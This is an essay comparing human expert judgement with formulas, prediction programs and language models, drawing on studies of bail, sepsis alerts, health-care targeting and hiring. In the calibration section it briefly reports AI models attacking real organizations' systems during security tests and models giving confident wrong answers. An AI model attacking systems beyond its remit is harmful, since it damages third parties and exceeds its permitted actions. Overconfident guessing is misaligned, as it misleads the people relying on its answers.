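Suppose a bail judge has *G* = 0.8, *Rₑ* = 0.7 and *Rₛ* = 0.75. Her predictions will correlate with what defendants do at 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.42. A statistician then studies her past decisions, works out what weight she usually gives to each fact and writes a formula that copies her. The formula has her weights, mistakes included, but applies them the same way every time, so its *Rₛ* is 1 and its correlation is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A formula that also had the best possible weights would reach 0.70, the highest that any formula of this kind could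 reach without new facts.

So a formula based on a person's past judgments can predict better than she does, even with no extra information. She may treat a missed court date as serious in the morning and as trivial at the end of a long afternoon. Those swings have nothing to do with the defendants, and the formula leaves them out. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satire that treats human deciders as a risky new technology, cites a real example: when pathologists unknowingly rated the severity of the same biopsy twice, their two ratings correlated at only 0.63.

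The full equation has a further term:

accuracy = *G* × *Rₑ* × *Rₛ* + *C* × √((1 − *Rₑ*²)(1 − *Rₛ*²))

*C* stands for whatever the expert knows that the weighted sum misses. It is positive if, for example, the judge is more lenient than usual with defendants whose families impress her, and those defendants do return more often than their records suggest. It also covers facts that matter only in combination. The general understanding that defenders of human judges have in mind would show up in *C*.

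With the numbers above, the square root is about 0.47, so the judge would need a *C* of about 0.30 to predict as well as her copy. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled results from 259 prediction tasks in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. The average *C* was 0.05. In tasks where the participants were experts it was 0.17, which would raise the judge from 0.42 to 0.50. Her knowledge of things outside the formula would then improve her accuracy, but her inconsistency would still reduce it by more.

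Across all the tasks, people's average accuracy was 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of formulas copying them was 0.64. The second figure was calculated from the equation, not by testing the formulas on new cases, so it may be somewhat too high. Experts were more consistent than novices, but not by enough to make their predictions more accurate overall, even after Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between the tasks.

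One of their comparisons favors people. In tasks with more than three cues, participants who had to find the cues themselves averaged 0.62 in accuracy, compared with 0.46 for those who were given them. The copies also had a smaller advantage when people found their own cues. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the suspicion that the classic studies left out much of what experts do well.

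Dawes knew of only one published case in which copies of experts had failed to beat the experts themselves. Forty-three bank loan officers tried to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74 percent of the firms and their copies about 72 percent. When a second researcher corrected some lopsided financial ratios and reanalyzed the data, 72 percent of the copies beat the officers they copied. Comparing each firm's assets with its liabilities did better than either the officers or the copies, at 80 percent.

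The equation also implies that when *Rₑ* is low, every predictor does badly, so beating an expert may not be much of an achievement. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Sunstein describes, 160 research teams used detailed records of children's lives up to age nine to predict how the children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. None of the teams predicted well, and for single events, such as a parent losing a job, they did only slightly better than chance. Their predictions were much closer to each other than to the truth. A welfare office choosing between a prediction program and its own staff should first ask whether to act on such predictions at all.

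A university dean raised a similar objection with Dawes about admissions. The formula correlated with later ratings at about 0.4 and the committee at about 0.2, and the dean wrote that "Twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that the formula still explained 16 percent of the variation between students, while the committee explained 4 percent. He also doubted that anybody could predict much of the rest. His answer is right for admissions, because a university with more applicants than places has to choose somehow. It is weaker where an office could decline to predict and treat everyone alike.

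### Judges and the bail program

The bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues updates this older research, using modern machine learning instead of a short sum and hundreds of thousands of real decisions instead of a few dozen students. Using data on people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, the researchers trained a program to estimate risk from facts available at the hearing, such as the charge and the defendant's record. They trained it on released defendants, whose later behavior was known. They then simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest.

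If the program had jailed as many people as the judges did, crime would have been up to 24.7 percent lower. Alternatively, it could have cut jailing by up to 42 percent, the figure Coglianese and Lai cite, with no change in crime. "Crime" in these figures means missed court dates, because under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court.

In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the program could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. They checked these outcomes because a judge may worry most about violence, or about jailing too many people from one racial group, and a program that predicts one outcome could do better on that outcome by doing worse on the others.

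The harder problem is that the data don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) names this difficulty after the fact that outcomes, or labels, exist only for the people whom an earlier decider selected. Suppose judges jail some defendants with mild records because they made threats in the courtroom. The program has only their records, and it has learned from released defendants that people with mild records usually behave well. It would score the defendants who made threats as safe, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

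Part of the solution is to compare strict judges with lenient ones. Courts in the study assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw roughly the same mix of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. The program then picks out the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. If 6 of those 10 missed court, only 12 of the remaining 80 did. The program would then release as many people as the strict judge, with two fewer missed appearances. The outcomes for all 80 are on record because the lenient judge released them. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls this method contraction because it shrinks a large group of released people.

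Contraction can test whether a program would choose additional people to jail better than strict judges do. It cannot test the release of people whom even the lenient judges jailed. A large cut in jailing would involve many such releases, so any estimate of its effects has to assume how those people would have behaved, usually from the behavior of released defendants with similar records. Kleinberg and colleagues tried several ways of allowing for what judges might have seen and still found large gains. Even so, the evidence that the program ranks defendants better than most judges is firmer than the evidence for how large the gains would be.

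The same problem affects Dawes's admissions study. The professors could only rate students whom the committee had admitted, so nobody knows how well the committee spotted the applicants who would have failed. The committee also admitted people partly based on its own ratings, so the admitted students had similar ratings. That would lower the correlation, so 0.19 probably understates how well the committee judged applicants.

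Sunstein reports research on bail in which algorithms outperformed 90 percent of judges but the best 10 percent outperformed the algorithms. Those judges seem to have made good use of information about the defendants or their circumstances that the algorithms lacked. They are the kind of expert that Dawes challenged his critics to produce, and premise 2 is true of the program when compared with them. But a defendant cannot choose his judge. Conversable Economist states a preference for an algorithm if a loved one faced a bail decision and the judge were unknown.

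### From formulas to language models

A scoring formula depends on people to find the facts and record them in a usable form. Language models can do some of this work. A model can find the mention of a hospital in the sister's statement, then search the file for the dates of the stay. According to Dawes, people were best at knowing what to look for, so language models compete with experts on a part of the job that formulas could never do.

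Language models also lack some of the formula's main advantage. A formula is perfectly consistent (*Rₛ* = 1), but a language model can judge the same case differently when someone rewords the question. In Baig and colleagues' test of research taste, for example, the models changed their estimates when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. The classic studies therefore do not show that a language model will beat an expert. It would have to weigh the facts better or find more of them, and researchers need to test whether it does.

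In 2025 Microsoft used 304 case conferences published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test a diagnostic system built from language models. Margondai and colleagues report that the system diagnosed between 80 and 85.5 percent of the cases correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20 percent.

Much of that gap comes from how Microsoft set up the comparison. The journal picks cases because they are exceptionally hard to diagnose. The physicians were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and the rules barred them from using search engines or consulting colleagues. A competent doctor with a baffling patient would do at least one of these. The system can recognize rare diseases that a generalist working alone will usually miss, which is valuable, but the result doesn't establish that hospitals would get four times as many correct diagnoses by replacing their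 doctors.

The published cases also don't test how a system would perform with ordinary patients. Most people who see a doctor about a headache have nothing seriously wrong with them. A system that suggested a rare disease for every one of them could do very well on the journal's cases but cause much needless testing, worry and expense in a clinic. In a written case, a doctor has also already examined the patient and decided which findings to record, much as the doctors in the Hodgkin's study did before the formula was applied. A fairer trial would take patients in the order they arrived and let the doctors work as they normally do. Someone would then compare each diagnosis with what the patient turned out to have, without knowing where the diagnosis came from.

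OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional work, came closer to normal conditions in some respects. Margondai and colleagues describe it as 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Professionals compared the results without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them, and rated the best model of 2025 as good as or better than the human expert in just under half of the tasks. The gap between them was much smaller than in Microsoft's study, and models have improved a great deal since. But the graders did not always agree, and they were judging the quality of work. Bail predictions and diagnoses face a stricter test because they can be checked against whether the defendant returned to court or the patient had the disease.

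### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Some experts have remarkable intuition. A chess master can see a strong move at a glance, and an experienced fire commander may order a crew out of a building moments before the floor collapses. The psychologist Gary Klein studied such experts, while Daniel Kahneman documented how intuition goes wrong. When they examined their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they largely agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to reliably predict outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether their intuition is right.

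Chess meets both conditions, while choosing shares that will do well over many years barely meets either, if at all. The first condition resembles a high *Rₑ* in the lens model, and it helps formulas as much as people. An expert whose work meets both conditions has earned some trust, but a system may still do better if the useful cues can be recorded.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that people's accuracy rose by 0.18 on average when they practised a prediction task. Information about how the cues were related to the outcome helped, but they found no evidence that simply telling people the outcome after each prediction did. If a released defendant with two missed court dates returns to court, the judge learns only that one such defendant returned. She would need hundreds of cases, and good records, to work out how much two missed dates should count.

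Bail judges rarely have records of how their decisions turned out. Like researchers, they face the problem of selective labels, because a judge who jails a man never finds out whether he would have returned to court. If she releases him and he fails to appear, a different judge may hear about it weeks later. Twenty years on the bench can make her faster and more confident without making her much more accurate. A court could help by giving its judges figures on which facts predict a missed appearance and how strongly, the same information a scoring formula contains.

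## How a system with a better average fails on unusual cases

A program can make fewer mistakes than people overall and still do badly on a small group of cases. Suppose a judge and a program decide the same 1,000 bail hearings. The program makes 250 mistakes and the judge makes 300. Twenty of the hearings involve something unusual, such as a hospital stay, and on those the program makes 16 mistakes and the judge makes 6. Premise 2 is then false for the 1,000 hearings overall but true for those twenty.

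These twenty cases are unusual, meaning the program's past record is a poor guide to how it will do on them. Someone who knew only that the program is right 75 percent of the time would expect it to get about fifteen of the twenty right, but it gets four. To give those hearings to the judge, a court would also need a way to identify them beforehand.

A lack of general judgement can lead to bad decisions in several ways. More data and better testing can fix some of these problems, but fixing others seems to require a system or person with a broader understanding of the world.

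### A decisive fact is missing

Meehl, whose book started the case for formulas, also supplied the best-known example against them. A sociologist uses an equation based on a professor's age, field and personality to predict a 90 percent chance that he will go to the movies tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, and no sensible person would keep the 90 percent estimate.

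The equation handled its inputs correctly, but none of them covered a broken leg. The sociologist could add that input, but the professor might also stay home because of a funeral, a burst pipe or a new grandchild. Suppose there are 200 such facts, each true on one evening in 10,000. Together they affect about 2 percent of evenings, but a record of 10,000 evenings would contain roughly one example of each, far too few to learn from. More data would therefore fix the common omissions but leave most of the rare ones. Anyone who knows what a broken leg is can work out the consequences the first time, without examples.

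Language models considerably weaken this objection. If a file mentions a broken leg, a model can take the injury into account without a separate input for it, because it has learned about injuries and movie theaters from ordinary text.

The remaining gap concerns facts that nobody has written down. A judge can see a defendant limp into court, while a model that reads only the transcript will miss the limp unless someone mentions it. A court could let the model produce questions for the defendant, but his file may contain nothing unusual that would prompt one about his leg. Judges can also miss facts that a defendant doesn't mention, but they can at least observe him.

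Better general reasoning should help a system give a recorded fact its proper weight. A court would also have to let the system see and hear more for it to weigh facts that were not recorded.

### Conditions change

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, and doctors need to treat it quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company whose software holds the records of more than 325 million patients, released a tool that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version combined recorded facts using weights, much like the formulas Meehl studied.

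Researchers usually rate such a tool by how often it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time and a perfect tool 100 percent. Epic reported 76 to 83 percent from its own tests at three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a University of Michigan study of 38,455 hospital stays, reported 63 percent. The tool missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent, even though it raised an alert for 18 percent of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

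Other hospitals had results similar to Michigan's. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled three outside studies of the sepsis tool and got a figure of 65 percent. In one network of nine hospitals, the figure ranged from 54 percent, barely better than a coin toss, to 72 percent.

Part of the drop came from how Epic tested the tool rather than from the move to new hospitals. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Because the tool also used antibiotics as a clue, it could do well in Epic's tests by picking out patients whom doctors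 had already begun to treat. The Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in, which made the task harder and much closer to what a hospital needs the tool to do.

The Covid pandemic is a clearer example of changed conditions. The University of Michigan's hospital turned off the sepsis tool's alerts in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A feverish patient who would once have been a likely sepsis case might now have Covid. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) calls a mismatch between the data developers used to build a system and the data it processes in use "dataset shift".

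*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts before and after each hospital's first Covid case. Over six weeks, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent. The total number of alerts rose by 43 percent, although the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The study did not measure accuracy, so the evidence that the alerts were false comes mainly from the Michigan staff who dealt with them.

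Nurses there had complained of too many alerts, and a committee then decided to stop the alerts. Neither group had years of data on Covid, but they knew that an epidemic had begun, that it caused fevers, and that a tool built earlier could not have allowed for it. General judgement is most useful in cases like this. The hospital needed it only once, for a decision about the tool, so a hospital can get this benefit without having a person approve each prediction.

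Epic has since fixed much of the tool's ordinary weakness with better data and testing. The redesigned version, released in 2022, is still a statistical program with no general understanding of illness, but each hospital can adjust it using records of its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version ranked pairs of patients correctly between 82 and 92 percent of the time, compared with 65 to 84 percent for the old one.

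False alarms remain common. When the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 74 to 87 percent of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms.

Local adjustment works for differences between hospitals and for slow changes, because past patients still resemble future ones. It cannot prepare a tool for the first weeks of a new epidemic, when there are no past patients to learn from. Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu cases from web searches, missed the swine flu epidemic, according to Finlayson and colleagues. A language model with access to the news might detect such a change sooner, if it also inferred what the news meant for its own predictions.

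### The system predicts the wrong outcome

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial tool that helps choose these patients. The tool uses a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3 percent of predicted cost qualified automatically. For the rest of the top 45 percent, the patients' own doctors considered whether to enroll them.

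The tool predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score that led to automatic enrollment, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26 percent.

The reason is that the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on an equally sick white patient. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including trouble getting to appointments, mistrust of doctors, and discrimination. They estimate that if the tool had chosen equally sick patients of both races, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

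More data of the same kind would not have fixed this. Even a perfect prediction of costs would rank a sick person who gets little care below a healthier person who gets a lot. To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, the researchers trained three new programs on the same patients, changing only what each program predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each program ranked highest.

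| What the program predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A company that judged the programs by how well they found expensive patients would choose the first, which finds the fewest Black patients and the least illness. The industry judged its products the same way. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten of the most widely used tools by how accurately they predicted costs.

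When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Together they tried a new prediction target that combined health with cost. With the original target, Black patients in the manufacturer's data had, in total, 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new target cut that excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent.

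Testing did fix most of the problem, but only after someone thought to test for illness as well as cost. A more intelligent system might not have helped. If a hospital asked a language model which patients most needed extra care, its answer might well include a warning that past spending is a poor guide. If the hospital asked it to predict costs, a better model would just predict them more accurately. People made the mistake when they chose cost as the target, even though they had all the general intelligence that defenders of human decisions want to preserve.

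### The system answers when it should decline

Some of these failures would do less harm if systems reported low confidence when they were likely to be wrong. Calibration is the match between how confident a person or system is and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain on 100 days, it rains on about 80 of them.

Good calibration over many cases can hide large errors on unusual ones. Suppose a bail program estimates a 40 percent risk of missing court for each of 1,000 defendants, and 400 of them miss it. The program is perfectly calibrated at that score. But suppose 20 of the defendants had missed earlier dates only because they were in the hospital, and their true risk is 5 percent. The program overestimates the risk for each of them by 35 percentage points, and a calibration check would not detect the error.

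A formula produces a score for anyone whose details are complete, however strange the case. Its designers can add rules for when to ignore the score. Epic, for example, recommends disregarding the new sepsis tool's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores varied too much in its tests. But 30 percent of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan met the definition of sepsis before the tool had a usable score. Rules like this also cover only the weaknesses that designers already know about.

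Language models can answer "I don't know", but they often fail to. Margondai and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models usually gave their confidence as 80 to 100 percent, whether or not their answers were right. One explanation they cite is that common training and testing methods reward confident guesses. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that leaves some answers blank.

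Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, designed its AA-Omniscience test to remove this incentive. A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining. For the questions that a model did not answer correctly, the firm also reports how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In its reports from October and November 2026, this guessing rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

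Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, but one has a guessing rate of 59 percent and the other of 4 percent. On the remaining 400 questions, the first gives 236 wrong answers and the second gives 16. Of the answers users receive, 28 percent are wrong with the first model and less than 3 percent with the second. An office could act on the second model's answers and send a person the questions the model declined, but the office would have to check every answer from the first.

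A model that answers more questions correctly is not necessarily better at declining the ones it would get wrong. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* showed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy in September 2026, at 67 percent, but with an overall score of 43. These figures imply that it answered roughly 24 percent of the questions wrongly and declined only about 9 percent. Its guessing rate, the share of questions it did not answer correctly that it got wrong instead of declining, was therefore above 70 percent. A tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest guessing rate, 1 percent, but a model can get a low rate by declining almost everything.

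Developers can improve this ability without making a model less knowledgeable. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the guessing rate fell from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rate rose to 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, so a newer version does not always guess less.

The test covers factual questions, and noticing a failure to recall a fact is easier than noticing that a situation is misleading. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some of its models had attacked real organizations' computer systems during security tests after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. They already had the evidence they needed, so more information alone might not have prevented the mistake.

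### People misjudge unusual cases too

A defender of automation can accept all these failures and still ask whether people do better on the same cases. Doctors miss sepsis too, and even the poor first version of Epic's tool flagged 183 patients at Michigan who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. Doctors also had to learn what Covid looked like during the pandemic. Their advantage over the tool was that they knew the situation was new, but this did not guarantee a correct diagnosis for each patient.

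Margondai and colleagues argue that experts, though far from perfectly calibrated, usually know the limits of their competence better than AI models do. This is plausible, but the studies they cite measured only the models. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to the accuracy of intuition. Their warning also applies to unusual cases, which experts get little practice with.

People also think a case is an exception when it isn't. Meehl thought that clinicians should overrule a formula only rarely. In his example, a formula predicts that someone will go to the movies, but he has broken his leg. The example is persuasive because a doctor can confirm the break and because it will almost certainly keep him at home. Few of the things that strike a judge as decisive are as easy to confirm and as predictive. A defendant's shaking hand, for example, is weak evidence of whether he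 will return to court.

Suppose the equation predicts on 1,000 evenings that the professor will go to the movies, and on 10 of them he has a broken leg. A friend who corrects those 10 predictions prevents 10 mistakes. But the friend also changes the prediction on 40 other evenings because the professor looks tired, and on 36 of them he goes anyway. The friend has prevented 14 mistakes and added 36, so the equation alone would have done better, even though the friend spotted every broken leg. Whether real experts do more good than harm by overriding a system depends on how often their overrides are right, which researchers have measured in several fields.

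The doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study could use their judgement in this way. They received information from their patients' medical records along with the tool's results, and they could recommend patients whom it had ranked too low. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores, and 29.2 percent if it had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health. Administrative rules also affected enrollment, so the doctors were not responsible for the whole result, but they corrected far less of the bias than a program that ranked patients by predicted health would have.

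## Whether people with the final say correct the system's errors

Premise 3 is that people who keep a decision make good use of the abilities that systems lack. Researchers can test this wherever people are free to override a system's recommendations. If people use their general judgement well, they will override the system mainly when it is wrong.

### Spotting a faulty score

When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing workers a risk score from 1 to 20, which a program calculated from the family's past contact with welfare services, the courts and other agencies. For the highest-risk calls, a worker who did not want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval.

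For a time, a software fault made some database queries return zeros for families who did have a record, so some of the program's scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, workers ordered an investigation in almost 60 percent of cases if the correct score was higher than the one shown, but in only about 30 percent of the others. The investigations suggest that the workers chose well, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that range.

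Workers did less well when a score was too high. The program marked some calls that workers could drop only with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66 percent of the marked calls and 57 percent of those marked by mistake, compared with about 45 percent of all calls.

The workers did pay attention to the program. After the county introduced it, they investigated 71 percent of the calls whose correct score was high, up from 58 percent before. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers coped with the fault partly because they could open the family's records and see the history the program had missed. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and newer workers who have always had a score may find it harder to catch errors.

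This fault was unusually easy to correct, because the people with the final say could find the right data with one search. The study is weaker evidence about whether people correct predictions that are wrong even when the data are right.

### Overrides on ordinary cases

People who catch some of a system's errors may still make decisions worse overall if they also override correct ones, so researchers need to look at the results of every override.

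Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. A program recommended release or detention for each defendant, and the judges overrode 18 percent of its recommendations. They detained 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

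A judge may override the program because she wants fewer people in jail, even if she accepts its ranking of who is risky. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the program at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the researchers compare those 80 with the 80 who have the lowest risk scores. If fewer of the judge's 80 miss court or are arrested again, her overrides have improved on the program's selections. Some of the program's 80 were in jail, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved if released, using outcomes from judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores. As in New York, the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

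By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the program, the figure Sunstein reports. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent of the judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, with a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way.

The skill of the other 10 percent seems real, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. These judges overrode the program about as often as their colleagues and had similar experience and politics. The only clear difference in background was that they were less likely to be former police officers.

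The better judges differed from the others in how they used information that the program lacked. The written report on each defendant included facts that did not affect the score, such as signs of mental illness. Angelova and colleagues built a second program that imitated the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the first one, much like the copies of experts that Dawes described. The better judges outperformed their copy, so the extra facts were helping them, while the other judges did worse than theirs. In lens-model terms, the better judges had a useful *C*, and the weaker ones mostly added inconsistency.

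The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, for example. They also overreacted to hearings about someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while on release. After such a hearing, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable drop in misconduct. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did, and mental health, drug use and money as less important.

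Premise 3 therefore seems true of about one judge in ten in this city. A defender of human judgement could reply that the court gave its judges little chance to use theirs. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing. Hearings took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked the defendant anything. The man with the discharge papers might never have had a chance to mention them. This is a good reason to hold better hearings, but premise 3 is about what people do when they keep a decision, and many courts are this busy.

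Hiring managers have similar trouble with overrides. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that filled low-skilled service jobs, where half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. The firms introduced a questionnaire that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The questionnaire itself helped, since people hired after its introduction stayed about 25 percent longer.

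The researchers then measured how often each of 445 managers made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while passing over a green one. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6 percent less time. (A standard deviation measures how far a typical value is from the average.)

Managers' exceptions do not seem to have reflected good reasons that the test missed, because the applicants they hired as exceptions left sooner than the ones they passed over. Hoffman and colleagues could compare the two groups because managers sometimes hired the passed-over applicants a month or more later. Green applicants in this position stayed about 14 percent longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow ones about 12 percent longer. Managers also did not appear to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity.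 In the firms that recorded hourly output, those who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers.

The data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may reflect green applicants turning the job down. The study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, which does not show that firms should ban exceptions altogether. These managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for good intuition.

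### A randomized trial in which the judge did better

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether a newly arrested person must deposit cash to go free or can sign a promise to return. In randomly selected hearings, the judge saw risk scores and a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature, both produced by a formula from the person's age and criminal history.

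Random selection partly solves the problem of missing outcomes. Both groups of hearings should include about the same share of people who would behave well if they only had to sign. If judges who see the score release five fewer of these people per hundred hearings on a signature, they must have demanded cash from five more. The researchers can therefore measure how much the score changes the number of errors, even though they cannot count all the errors in either group.

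Across 1,891 cases, seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. With or without the score, the judge did better than both the formula alone and a large language model tested in the same way.

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the formula alone, so this part of the result depends on cases where the formula and the judge disagreed. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), there were 357 cases in which the judge accepted a signature although the formula recommended cash, and 159 in which the judge required cash although the formula recommended a signature. The court knows what happened in the 357 cases because those people went free on a signature. If, for example, one in five of them misbehaved, the formula was right in about 71 cases and the judge in about 286. Even if the formula was also right in all 159 of the other cases,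 its total would be only 230, still below the judge's. The researchers' method is more refined, but it also resolves missing outcomes in the formula's favor. The difference was statistically significant for missed court dates and for new violent crime.

This study and the one from the mid-Atlantic city made different comparisons, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the program's cutoff so that it released as many people as each judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the formula's recommendations unchanged. The formula was harsher than the judge, recommending cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the judge demanded it in 25 percent. Since most defendants behave well, a harsher judge or formula will usually make more mistakes of this kind, even if it ranks people well by risk.

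Suppose that 15 of 100 defendants would miss court. The table compares a judge with a formula at two different cutoffs.

| Decider | Demands cash from | Of whom would miss court | Needless demands | Missed dates not foreseen | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 6 | 19 | 9 | 28 |
| Formula, strict cutoff | 36 | 9 | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| Formula, same rate as judge | 25 | 7 | 18 | 8 | 26 |

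The formula does worse than the judge at its strict cutoff but better when set to match the judge's own rate. The cutoff may also explain the similar result in the Wisconsin trial, although the judge there may have been unusually good or the formula unusually weak. A court considering delegating these decisions would need both kinds of comparison. The Wisconsin method shows how the recommendations would perform as they are, and the other method shows whether a different cutoff could fix them.

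The total also gives needless cash bail the same weight as a missed court date. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as needless bail might prefer the strict formula. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method allows for different weights. They describe their findings as an illustration based on interim data.

Unlike the other two studies, the hotline study measured whether workers noticed wrong scores, not whether their overrides did more good than harm overall. The Allegheny workers' overrides might have done more harm than good, and the weaker bail judges might have noticed a database that had filled with zeros. The studies are consistent with people improving decisions when they have a relevant fact that the system lacks, and worsening them when they have only a different impression of the same case.

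### Automation bias

The judges and managers in these studies often overrode systems, but people can also make the opposite mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output when one's own evidence should have raised doubt. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a doctor orders an invasive test that the patient does not need.

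A common explanation for why people miss a system's errors is that they have limited attention and direct it where they expect trouble. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) attributes this account to Parasuraman and Manzey, whose 2010 review covered research on aviation, medicine and the military. If a system has been right the last hundred times, checking it again can seem like a waste of effort.

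Lack of time also makes errors harder to catch. Suppose an official has to decide on 60 recommendations an hour, and checking one properly takes five minutes. She can check at most 12 and has to approve the other 48 almost unread, so the system in effect makes most of the decisions. If 3 of the 60 are wrong and she cannot tell which to check, she will catch only about one error in five. About 19 out of 20 of her checks will find nothing wrong, which gives her little reason to keep making them.

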